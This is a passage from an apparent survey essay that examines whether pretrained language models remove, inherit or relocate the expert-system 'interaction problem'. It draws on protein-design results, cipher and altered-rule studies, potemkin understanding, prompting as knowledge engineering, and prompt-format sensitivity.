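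The 10.9% is therefore the result of several models used together, with GPT-6.2 supplying the shapes. This setup resembles Chandrasekaran's design for diagnosis, where a classifier passed its results to a separate assembler. Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life sciences research, said key stages still need specialised systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

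In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself. It received the structures of minibinders attached to their targets, without the original sequences, and proposed new ones. Of 296 designs, 123 bound. In a third experiment, it redesigned the parts of small antibodies that bind their target, and 128 of 182 versions showed binding.

OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones on computational tests. The figures below come from Infobae and from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. All are success rates except the last row, which gives average TM-scores. These measure how closely a predicted structure matches the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

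| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a given fragment | 43.7% (internal OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% (internal OpenAI model) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | about 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a whole structure from its sequence | 0.38 (internal OpenAI model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

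The first three rows support the removal view. The general system's breadth did not worsen its results on three of the four tasks, although the usual account of specialisation predicts worse results on each task.

General models from other companies can also interpret protein sequences. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) tested models on protein sequences without giving them any tools. In one test, they changed a single amino acid that an enzyme needs to work. As a control, they made the same type of change at a position with no known function. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 classified as active 3 of the 58 disabled enzymes and all 58 controls. To do this, a model has to connect a sequence with knowledge of how enzymes work. Fable 5.2 also named a correct family for 39 of 45 sampled proteins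 and predicted structural features well above chance.

### One store or many

Success on many tasks shows that a model has broad knowledge, but that knowledge may be in a single store that every task uses or in many smaller stores that each serve one kind of task.

Bommasani and colleagues called this the "one model–many model" question. They thought the weights GPT-3 used for arithmetic probably had little to do with those it used to translate English into French, but they regarded the extent of sharing as unknown.

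The training error L depends only on the probabilities a network assigns to the next token, so two networks that assign the same probabilities have the same error, even if one stores a fact once and the other stores it five times. A limited number of weights creates some pressure to store a fact only once, but how much depends on the size of the network and on how often each kind of text appears in training. A model could learn from case reports to go from alcoholism to the pneumococcus, and learn separately from leaflets to go from the disease to alcoholism. It would then be like Bylander and Chandrasekaran's engineer, who wrote one set of rules for diagnosis and another for prediction.

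The protein results include a similar pair of tasks. In the second experiment, about two-fifths of the sequences GPT-6.2 designed from a structure bound their target. When it predicted whole structures from sequences, its average TM-score was only 0.26, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026). If both tasks used the same knowledge of how sequences fold, one might expect a smaller gap. The comparison is loose, however, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Many sequences can suit one structure, but predicting a structure requires placing a whole chain of amino acids in roughly one correct arrangement.

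Claude Opus 4.6, an older model in Mungall and Joachimiak's study, was uneven in a way that is harder to explain by difficulty alone. This part of the test used kinases, enzymes that need both a particular aspartate and a particular lysine (two kinds of amino acid). Opus 4.6 reported the change in 18 of 20 kinases when the researchers replaced the aspartate, but in only one of the same 20 when they replaced the lysine. Fable 5.2, a newer model, reported all 40 changes.

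Some scientists suspect that general models partly reproduce biological data from their training, and OpenAI has not disclosed which data it used. Simple copying cannot explain all of the designs, since 38 of the 123 successful sequences in the second experiment shared only 30–50% of their amino acids with the originals. But memory clearly played a part in the enzyme study. Mungall and Joachimiak gave the models 20 proteins that a reference database names as inactive kinases. Fable 5.2 called 18 of them inactive, but in 17 of its answers the name it gave the protein already contained "inactive" or "pseudokinase". The same model could therefore answer one kind of question by examining the sequence in some cases and recalling a label in others.

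Using the same weights for everything can also make a model worse at some tasks. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a general language model to predict protein structures. A specialised component produced the structures, receiving information about the protein only through the language model's internal states. After this training, the model's score on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general academic knowledge, fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. Narrow training often makes a model worse at other things, and mixing in more general text might have prevented the drop. Still, the result shows that two bodies of knowledge can compete for the same weights, which is different from two tasks sharing the same knowledge.

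A defender of the removal view can reply that none of this matters to the user. If training produces a thousand task-specific stores without any human labour, nobody has to prepare knowledge for those thousand tasks. This is a good reply for the many tasks that are common in the training text. It is less convincing for a task without close precedents, or for a fact that appeared in only one kind of document, because a suitable store may not exist. A developer correcting a fact might also leave the old version in some of the stores, whereas with a single store one change would reach every task, as Chandrasekaran hoped to achieve with his functional representation.

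The removal view therefore needs evidence that a model can carry particular knowledge from one use to another. Researchers could teach a model a new fact in one kind of text, then test whether it can use that fact in a task that never appeared alongside it. They could also examine the model's internal workings. Bommasani and colleagues suggested finding the mechanism a model uses to add numbers and checking whether it uses the same mechanism in word problems. Evidence of shared internal features would help for the same reason. The fourth premise needs a separate test that compares plain requests with carefully prepared ones, which also bears on the relocation view.

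## The case that pretrained models inherit the problem

On the inheritance view, predicting text is a task like any other, and a network performs it with one particular method. If so, a model's knowledge depends on a task and an inference strategy, as MYCIN's rules did. This contradicts the removal argument, which is that text prediction is so broad that the knowledge a model gains from it favours no particular use. Pretraining doesn't rely on an engineer with limited time to decide what to write down, but it has other limits.

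### Text prediction as a task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) examines pretraining in detail, using a method from cognitive science that explains a system by the problem that shaped it. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, live on thousands of seeds that they bury each year, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on buried food. For a language model, the problem consists of the training task (predicting the next word), the training distribution (internet text) and the architecture (a neural network). The paper does not discuss the interaction problem, but both reasons for it can be restated in these terms.

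The relevance reason becomes a matter of how common each use of knowledge is in the training text. Suppose we sort the tokens in that text by the use they call for. If use u accounts for a share p_u of the tokens, and the network's average error on them is L_u, then the total error is

L = Σ p_u L_u.

Getting better at a use therefore lowers L in proportion to how common that use is. According to McCoy and colleagues, the simple cipher rot-13 appears about 60 times as often in internet text as rot-2, a similar cipher. The same improvement in decoding would then lower L about 60 times as much for rot-13. Training includes the rare use, which an engineer would have left out, but gives it very little weight.

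The encoding reason applies to the forward pass, which sends the text so far through a fixed series of layers once to compute the probabilities for the next token. Knowledge reduces the prediction error only if this single pass can use it to get from the words already present to the next one. A sentence that mentions alcoholism before the pneumococcus trains the network to produce "pneumococcus" after "alcoholism", but may do little for a question that starts from the pneumococcus. Thinking relaxes this limit because the model can run many passes and take its own intermediate text as input, but every pass still uses the same weights.

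On this account, the dependence is a matter of degree. A model may well use a fact in several forms, but it should do better with forms that were common in training, even when rare forms are no harder.

### Clancey's argument that knowledge is not stored

Clancey, who had tried to teach students from MYCIN's rules, later took a more radical position. In *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted*, Clancey (1989) wrote that "knowledge is not a substance that can be stored" and argued that it is something an observer ascribes to a person or machine to explain regular patterns in how it deals with its surroundings. He compared such descriptions to tennis elbow, which nobody can explain by examining the arm or the game alone, because it results from a long history of the two together. In an interview, the expert and the engineer build a model for a purpose, often for the first time, rather than retrieving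 rules from the expert's memory.

Clancey relied on the same 1982 paper by Newell that Guarino later used, but drew almost the opposite conclusion. Guarino took the knowledge level to describe what a system knows apart from any written form, which made reuse look possible. Clancey thought it described a system together with its environment, so nothing at that level could be taken out and used elsewhere.

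*The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling* (Clancey, 1989) discusses a program by Philip Agre that represents objects by their role in what the program is doing. After the program kicks an ice cube, one of its terms stands for the cube that the kicked one will hit. That description is useless to a program doing anything else. Clancey argues that all representations in computer programs are of this kind, including those that look like neutral maps of the world.

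If he is right, "the model knows that alcoholism raises the risk of pneumococcal meningitis" is shorthand for a pattern in the model's answers. The pattern results from training to predict text, much as tennis elbow results from playing tennis. If the model gives the fact in response to one kind of prompt but omits it in response to another, the observer's description is too general.

This is a useful warning against treating weights as a store of separate facts, but it predicts very little. It applies to people as much as to programs, and it is compatible with a model that answers every form of a question correctly, since an observer could ascribe very general knowledge to that model. McCoy and his colleagues' account is easier to test because it predicts which uses should fail.

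### Common and rare versions of one procedure

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on online forums use rot-13, a shift of 13 places, to hide spoilers. Anyone who can decode one shift cipher can decode all 25, because the procedure is the same. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the size of the shift and a worked example, and asked it to decode ordinary sentences. It got 82% right with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three and 2% with a shift of two. It scored at least 50% on each of the three shifts that were most common in a large sample of web text (one, three and 13), and under 3% on all the others.

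The same pattern appeared in simpler tasks:

| Common version | GPT-4 accuracy | Rarer version | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Convert Celsius to Fahrenheit (× 9/5, + 32) | 33% | Apply a similar formula (× 7/5, + 31) | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | Sort them in descending order | 80% |

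The last row is a useful control because web text mentions ascending and descending order at similar rates, whereas it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 had trouble with reversal only where the reversed order was rare in web text.

Another experiment kept the cipher the same and changed the answers. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the result. GPT-4's accuracy with rot-13 was 51% on the original sentences and 13% on the shuffled ones. They explain this with Bayes' rule:

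P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

Only one message fits a given cipher text, so the first factor on the right should determine the answer. If the network estimates that factor only roughly, several messages remain possible, and the second factor is highest for the most ordinary one. For a cipher text with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

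These results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers used basic prompts that did not ask for step-by-step work, and they claimed that rare versions are harder for language models, not impossible. A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Most of the gap between common and rare versions had gone. For example, o1 scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones.

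On ciphers, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% to 92% depending on how probable the answer was. When every word in a list began with the letter i, which makes sorting harder, o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also used far more thinking tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, though its scores on the two were nearly equal. Bredeweg had observed that engineers could make one representation serve more tasks by accepting more computation, and o1 seems to show a similar tradeoff.

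Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these exact tests on models from 2026, so the gaps may have closed.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed a rule in each of 11 tasks that models did well and checked separately whether the model understood the change. When asked to work step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base ten and 38.6% in base nine, where the number after 8 is written 10. It could say which number comes next in base nine 90% of the time, so misunderstanding the rule explains only a small part of the drop.

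Programming and chess gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly predicted what 73.5% of Python programs would do, but only 24.8% when told that lists are numbered from one instead of zero. When asked whether chess openings were legal, a task where guessing would score 50%, it was right 87.8% of the time. That fell to 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped starting places, even though GPT-4 made no mistakes about where the pieces now stood.

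One of their follow-up tests poses a problem for the inheritance view. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base nine rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. GPT-4 could therefore do most of the sums without any change to its weights once someone had prepared the prompt, as the relocation view predicts. The remaining gap of about 11 points is harder to interpret, because sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average. Wu and colleagues also found that performance on the ordinary and altered versions usually rose and fell together, and concluded that models combine transferable reasoning with memorised procedures.

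*The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) tests models with altered facts instead of altered rules. It uses 214 pairs of questions about a football database. One version of the database was accurate, and the other had changes to facts such as national capitals and players' birth dates. The correct answer was always the one in the tables supplied. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions when it only had to read one cell. Its accuracy was 10 points lower on the altered version when it had to combine tables, and 19 points lower when it also had to work out which rows mattered, for example by finding a player's last transfer before a certain date. In many of the changed answers that the researchers inspected, the models had begun to use real-world facts as justification.

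This looks like stored knowledge interfering with a use it doesn't suit. But the effect was small in the best model tested, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, whose score on the hardest questions fell from 94.6% to 89.2%, a difference of four questions out of 74. Both Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-Mini are small models, and the prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

Larger models show some sign of the same intrusion. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro observations from a world with different physics. It reports that in one trial Claude wrote of bodies speeding up or slowing down, although no observation described a change of speed during a fall. The study had only 15 trials, so it illustrates the kind of error that the inheritance view predicts but does not show how common it is.

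### Defining a concept and using it

MYCIN could apply its rules but could not explain them to a student. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looks for the opposite failure, in which a model explains a concept correctly and then misapplies it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly described an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that broke it, and then recognised that the line didn't rhyme.

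Their definition starts from how people take exams. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each possible example or statement as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. A keystone is a small set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation would answer correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with f* on the keystone but not everywhere else. The name refers to the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

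The researchers used definitions as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time both when asked to produce an example under given constraints and when asked to edit one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when asked to recognise examples, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

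The assumption about people is open to doubt. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions and pass exams without deep understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues judged that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they did not give the tasks to a human comparison group.

They also asked each model to produce an example of a concept and later judge whether its own example was valid. On a scale from 0 (always consistent) to 1 (random), GPT-4o scored 0.64. Two models that think before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more consistent, scoring 0.03 and 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 still didn't use definitions reliably, failing 52% of the editing tasks after defining the concept correctly.

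Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the idea to more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. Normally the solver then applies the rule to one new grid. Beger and colleagues also asked for five other uses of the rule:

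- write it as a program
- decide which of five new pairs follow it
- create a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one

On 400 well-known puzzles, the five models solved between 63% and 89% in the normal way but passed all five other tests on only 21–58%, a drop of 25 to 52 points depending on the model. Part of the drop is expected, because five tests give a model five chances to fail. The change in the models' ranking is more informative. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 on the normal test by 72.9% to 63.4%, but passed all five other tests on only 20.6% of puzzles, compared with 38.6% for Kimi. Skill at one use of a rule was therefore a poor guide to skill at the others.

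The paper also reports that when a model's program was correct and another of its answers was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a correct program and a wrong answer will nearly always disagree. The figure mainly rules out that the model misread the puzzle and followed the wrong rule throughout. It matters more how often a correct program is paired with a wrong answer.

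On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1–8% of the time. But they also did worse on the normal test, and Beger and colleagues mostly ran them at low reasoning effort. There was no formal study of how people do on the same five tests.

### Passing weakness or lasting dependence

A defender of the removal view can point out that many of these failures have shrunk quickly. Reasoning training nearly closed the acronym gap within about a year. In the protein study by Mungall and Joachimiak, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always missed one kind of disabling change, while the newer Claude Fable 5.2 noticed it every time. A fixed link between knowledge and use should not disappear so easily from one model to the next.

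People also have trouble with unfamiliar variants. For example, most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday causal reasoning. The people averaged 71%. Small changes in wording often caused mistakes in both groups, and both tended to find the same kinds of question difficult. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could handle an altered rule given enough time, but they did not test this.

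The comparison with people is a good reply to the claim that these failures show models lack real understanding, but not to the inheritance view. If human knowledge also depends on how people have practised using it, the interaction problem is more general than knowledge engineers thought, as Clancey would have expected. The speed at which models are improving is a more serious objection to the inheritance view.

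A falling error rate is compatible with both explanations, because accuracy can't differ much between two versions of a task when the model makes almost no mistakes on either. Researchers can make both versions harder until the model starts to fail, as McCoy and his colleagues did with o1. If the model still does worse on the rare version, and they had predicted this from its frequency in training text, that favours a lasting dependence on frequency. They should also count thinking tokens, because a rare version that takes several times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy is still harder for the model, although many users would not care.

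The kind of mistake also helps distinguish a model that is merely weak from one whose knowledge is tied to familiar uses. The weak model should make scattered errors, while the other should tend to give the familiar answer, such as the real capital instead of the one in the table. Format sensitivity alone does not distinguish them, because a weak model may be erratic in any format.

Repeating a test can help to identify erratic behaviour. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles that it had passed in all five uses. Trying each of the five uses once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for trying a single use five times. Without the task of creating new pairs, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of these failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability. But the sample was unfavourable to the inheritance view, because choosing puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already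 passed in every use tends to exclude puzzles that it consistently fails in one use.

The most direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of rot-2 and rot-13 text and see whether the gap follows the frequencies. If rot-2 became easier than rot-13 when it was more common, the dependence would come from training and not from the cipher. If a larger model learned both equally well from very unequal amounts of text, the dependence would look temporary. Experiments on the reversal curse, in which a model learns a fact in one direction but fails to give it in the other, apply the same method to single facts.

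## The case that the problem moves from encoding knowledge to prompting for it

GPT-4 could do most sums in base nine once its prompt included worked examples, without any change to its weights. On the view that the problem has moved to prompting, this case is typical: nobody had to encode the knowledge in the weights, but whoever prepares the prompt for a task does much of a knowledge engineer's old job at a later stage.

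Suppose a hospital wants to use the information in a model about alcoholism and meningitis both to help doctors choose antibiotics and to teach students. For the doctors, someone has to add the hospital's prescribing guidelines to the prompt and specify which questions the doctor must answer before the model suggests a drug. For the students, someone has to write a prompt with instructions to give reasons and to withhold the answer until the student has tried. Neither prompt would suit the other job, although both use the same weights.

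Both reasons for the interaction problem could then apply to the prompt. The relevance reason applies because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the task influences which documents and instructions people include. The encoding reason applies if the wording, order and layout of this text affect how well the model uses it.

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to saying that the problem moves to prompting. It holds that the general abilities a model gains in training do not automatically produce good results on specific tasks. Prompts specify what to do and how to approach it, and the rest of the context supplies the knowledge and evidence. According to *Knowledge Activation* (2026), what to put in the context and how to structure it remain underexplored in businesses. Some researchers now test the form of this material. For example, *Skill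 Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) varies the form of the documents that the model receives while keeping the tasks fixed.

### Old parts and new ones

*Knowledge Engineering with Language Models and Neural Methods* calls for a mapping between prompt engineering and knowledge engineering. A rough one looks like this:

| Expert system | Language model |
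|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Weights and retrieved documents |
| Problem-solving method | Instructions |
| Inference engine | The network that processes the prompt |
| Eliciting knowledge from experts | Designing and testing prompts |

Instructions match methods only loosely. CSRL carried out its establish-and-refine procedure exactly as programmed, whereas an instruction to reject a category before considering its subcategories only makes a model more likely to do so. The model's training data probably also includes many accounts of how doctors and mechanics diagnose faults, so the instruction may select a method the model has already learned. The weights therefore correspond to the domain knowledge, the library of methods and the inference engine.

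The claim that the problem moves to prompting fits elicitation even less well, because prompt design has not replaced interviews with experts. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Siemens that produces visualisations of simulation data. Only a few people knew how to make good visualisations. The developers combined a language model with retrieved material and rules they had codified from those people's expertise.

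Such knowledge may never have appeared in any training text. If so, the model needs it simply because it never learned it, which does not support the relocation view. The interaction problem would return if the developers had to rewrite the rules before another program could use them, for example to check the simulations for errors.

People can sometimes reuse this kind of text. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) describes a system in which scientists write documents, called skills, that contain vocabulary, parameter limits and strategies for efficient computation. The model uses the same skill to translate "European" into the code EUR and to help plan how to move data. This reuse counts against a strong form of the relocation view, though both uses belong to the same scientific workflow.

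### Two futures for knowledge engineering

In *Knowledge Engineering using Large Language Models*, Allen, Stork and Groth describe their field as translating knowledge from natural language into a formal language, which lets machines reason with it predictably, efficiently and repeatably. From this description they develop two scenarios for how language models might affect knowledge engineering.

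In one, the model is a component or tool. Allen and his colleagues review the activities in CommonKADS, the later version of the KADS methodology, and suggest a model could help question experts, organise their answers, generate test cases and propose updates. The system may still have a formal knowledge base, and somebody still has to decide its form. *Accelerating Knowledge Graph and Ontology Engineering With Large Language Models* (2025) also expects models to speed up this work, but argues that dividing ontologies into modules will be central.

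In the other scenario, knowledge engineering consists entirely of writing prompts. Allen and his colleagues would redefine the CommonKADS hierarchy of task types in terms of patterns for writing prompts. Like Chandrasekaran in his work on generic tasks, they hold that different kinds of task need different treatment, but they move that treatment into the prompt.

They add that this scenario works only if reasoning in natural language is predictable enough, and see models' tendency to invent facts as an obstacle. They leave open whether models will reduce the cost of knowledge engineering or introduce new costs in development, maintenance and oversight. Their article sets out a research agenda and includes no experiment on either point.

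One hope for foundation models was that experts without formal training could do the elicitation themselves. *Improving Ontology Requirements Engineering with OntoChat and Participatory Prompting* reports a setback with OntoChat, a chatbot that helps people work out what an ontology should cover. Users had to prompt it to write user stories, which describe what someone needs from the ontology, and in early evaluations they struggled to do this well. The researchers then tried sessions in which one of them helped users with the prompts. The experts benefited from having this intermediary, though they no longer needed one who knew a formal language.

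### Knowledge engineers at a hackathon

Koutsiana, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Prompting*, studied knowledge engineers using language models at a four-day hackathon in August 2023. The 39 participants, 31 of them PhD students, came from 15 institutions and worked in seven groups on tasks such as extracting facts from text and matching the concepts in two ontologies. Six groups used ChatGPT, some alongside other models. Two researchers observed the 30 consenting participants without joining in. The team also analysed each group's report and slides, and interviewed 14 participants afterwards.

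Many participants found it slow to revise a prompt until it gave the results they wanted, and some wanted ready-made templates. One said the trickiest part came after the group had found a prompt that worked well enough, because the model's responses were still inconsistent. The inconsistency mattered most when a script sent thousands of prompts, since a single syntax error in a response could stop the script. Even when participants specified an output format, they had trouble turning the responses into usable data.

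Another interviewee described a problem that is almost the reverse of the relevance reason, which was that builders of expert systems left out knowledge the task did not need. Given a sentence of the form "X was born in Y", a model might add that Y is part of the European Union. Someone then had to check this unrequested knowledge and decide whether to keep it.

Participants disagreed about whether prompting was a skill. Some considered it trial and error that any developer could manage, while others thought they were missing useful techniques. Traditional expertise helped in some cases. One interviewee got better results by adding context to the prompt, such as the structure of an existing dataset, but another found that extra context made no difference. Several wanted to know more about ontologies so that they could judge the model's output. Some tasks had no reference answer, and an expert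 had to check the output by hand.

The study is good evidence that preparing prompts took real effort in 2023. But Koutsiana and colleagues did not compare that effort with the effort of building the same thing by hand, and the participants worked under time pressure with models that are now old. Koutsiana and colleagues also did not test whether one group's prompt would have worked for another group's task, which is the main question about the interaction problem.

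### Using a model to fill a knowledge base

A laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute uses a language model as a tool to extend a store of knowledge that people can inspect. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) argue that the model should not itself serve as an agent's store of knowledge, because people cannot find and correct the source of an error in it. The laboratory's ontology has about 9,000 concepts and took three decades to build, and its lexicon links about 30,000 English word senses to those concepts.

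The researchers gave their system a short text about replacing a fuse in a ship's power panel. Its language analyser flagged six unknown words and two missing senses of known words, and it could not determine how "power" and "panel" were related in "power panel". Anthropic's Claude 4.5 then proposed the missing entries. One instruction was to insert the fuse into a "holder", and the ontology required the destination of an insertion to be a physical object or a place. Claude mapped "holder" to the existing concept of a container and specified that this container is an instrument for holding. In total, Claude produced nine lexicon entries and two new concepts, amperage and power panel.

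All the entries passed automatic checks against the ontology, such as whether the parts of a device are physical objects. These checks catch contradictions, but a consistent entry can still be wrong. Nirenburg and colleagues did not measure accuracy at scale or the time saved. Their step-by-step account of how Claude chose the entries is a reconstruction and may not match what the model computed.

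The system also does not create a new concept if an existing one supports the inferences that the context and the application require. This keeps the ontology small, but the contents of the knowledge base then depend on its use. For example, the system linked "fuse" to the concept of a circuit breaker, with some added constraints. A blown fuse has to be replaced, while a tripped breaker can be reset, so an entry that is adequate for understanding one set of instructions might need more detail before a program could use it to plan repairs. The language model may greatly reduce the effort of encoding, but the relevance reason still applies to the result.

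### Does a prompt belong to the symbol level?

Guarino defended reusable knowledge by separating what a system knows from how people write it down, and a defender of language models can apply the same distinction to prompts. Newell (1980) introduced the distinction in his address *The Knowledge Level*, which placed encoding entirely at the symbol level. A prompt is text, so it also belongs to the symbol level. If changing the prompt changes the answer, the cause may be how the model accesses its knowledge, and the knowledge itself need not be tied to a task.

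Suppose a model omits alcoholism when a user asks who is at risk of pneumococcal meningitis, but includes it when the user adds "consider both medical and social factors". Someone who didn't know about the connection could not learn it from the added words, which don't mention alcohol, so the fact must have come from the weights. Adding "Consider whether the patient drinks" would be different, because it contains part of the answer.

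This test is useful because some parts of a prompt add knowledge. A retrieved guideline may contain facts that the model lacks. An instruction to rule out common causes first adds a method, which fits neither of Newell's two levels neatly. *The Expertise Level* (2022) describes a knowledge-use level that Luc Steels placed between those two, which covers matters such as dividing a task into parts and carrying them out. A researcher who changes the facts, the method and the wording together cannot tell which restored the answer.

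Newell's definition of knowledge can also support the other side. He defines it as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. Under this principle, an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. If a model's goal is to answer the question and it knows about alcoholism, it should mention alcoholism without a hint. When it doesn't, the observer may have to ascribe the knowledge to the model and the hint together.

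A single omission does not show that the model lacks the knowledge, because Newell called the knowledge level "radically incomplete". People who know a set of axioms often miss what follows from them, and Newell expected the symbol level to explain such lapses. But if a model regularly left out alcoholism when people asked in ordinary ways, it would be misleading to say that the model simply knew the fact. The model may have general knowledge that prompts do not reliably elicit, but the distinction between the levels cannot establish that it does.

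### Objections from both sides

Someone who thinks the problem is gone can object that writing a few words of instruction is not comparable to months of encoding. If preparing knowledge for one task takes E hours of work, preparing it separately for N tasks takes N × E hours. With a pretrained model, users spend N × c hours, where c is the time needed to prepare one prompt. The claim that the problem moves to prompting is true as long as c is above zero, but it hardly matters if c is only the time it takes to type a sentence.

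Defenders of the relocation view can point out that many instructions are much longer than a sentence. *SkillCODER* (2026) describes skills for AI agents as multi-section documents covering constraints, workflows, exceptions and worked examples, and notes that people sell them on online marketplaces. However, people may write and buy instructions that a model does not need, so the case depends on how much worse the model does without them. *mimeo* (2026) cites a test in which 39 of 49 public skills brought no improvement on software tasks.

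Software can also take over some of the work. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* describes GEPA, a method that improves prompts using a model's reflections on its earlier attempts and feedback from the task. Someone still has to decide what counts as success, but that may take much less effort than writing the instructions. But *Knowledge Activation* reports that repeated optimisation can reduce a context to a short, generic prompt, and that successive rewrites can remove detail. If researchers solve these problems, c could become small even for tasks that now need long instructions.

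Another objection, from the inheritance view, is that a model that needs special instructions has not made its knowledge portable. A prompt may work because it recreates the kind of text in which the model learned a fact. If so, the knowledge is still tied to its original form, and the prompt writer is working around an interaction problem that remains inside the model.

The reply is that no wording of a question could have made MYCIN explain its rule about tetracycline, because its knowledge base did not contain the explanation. A language model can give different answers to different prompts from the same weights, so its knowledge is at least available for more than one use.

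If a model can use a fact only when the prompt resembles the original training text, that is evidence for the inheritance view. The relocation view is more likely to be right if each task needs its own instructions but many wordings of them work.

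## How much answers change with the format of the prompt

Researchers measure format sensitivity by asking a model the same questions repeatedly and changing only details that should not affect the meaning. In some early results, a change of punctuation apparently turned a useless model into a good one. Later work traced much of this effect to how researchers scored the answers. The remaining effect is smaller, and it tends not to show in average scores.

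### Separators, spacing and capitals

The best-known figures come from FormatSpread, a program that searches through formats a user might plausibly choose. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built it for prompts with labelled fields, such as "Passage:" followed by a text and "Answer:" followed by a gap. FormatSpread can change the separator after a label, the spacing or punctuation between fields, and the capitalisation of the labels. In multiple-choice questions it can also switch the option labels between letters, digits and Roman numerals. It keeps the wording of the field labels, the worked examples and the order of the examples the same.

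For formats p₁ to pₙ, the measure of sensitivity is the gap between the best and the worst:

spread = max accuracy(pᵢ) − min accuracy(pᵢ).

FormatSpread tries formats on small batches of questions, because running every format on every question would take too much compute. It uses half its compute budget on the formats that look best so far and half on those that look worst.

Sclar and her colleagues applied this to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. People usually quote their figure of 76 points, which is the largest spread they report for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, but the median spread with ten formats per task was 7.5 points. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats gave a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A spread is the gap between the best and worst formats tried, so it can only grow as researchers try more formats, and it is usually larger than the difference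 between two formats picked at random.

One of the largest effects came from a task in which LLaMA-2-7B had to say whether the stereotype in a passage was about gender, profession, race or religion. It was right 4.3% of the time when the prompt had colons after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% of the time when it didn't. Guessing would score 25%, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the lower score. A model could score that badly by giving the same rare label to nearly every passage.

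The effects of formatting changes followed no obvious pattern. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the scores before, between and after the changes were in random order. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so these results could not be turned into a general guide to good formatting.

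Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed even less. They gave models worked examples followed by a question, and varied only the character separating the examples, trying 30 in all, including a comma, a hash and a line break. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 to 29 points for three models with seven to nine billion weights, and 16 points for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the gaps for the same four models were only 2 to 10 points.

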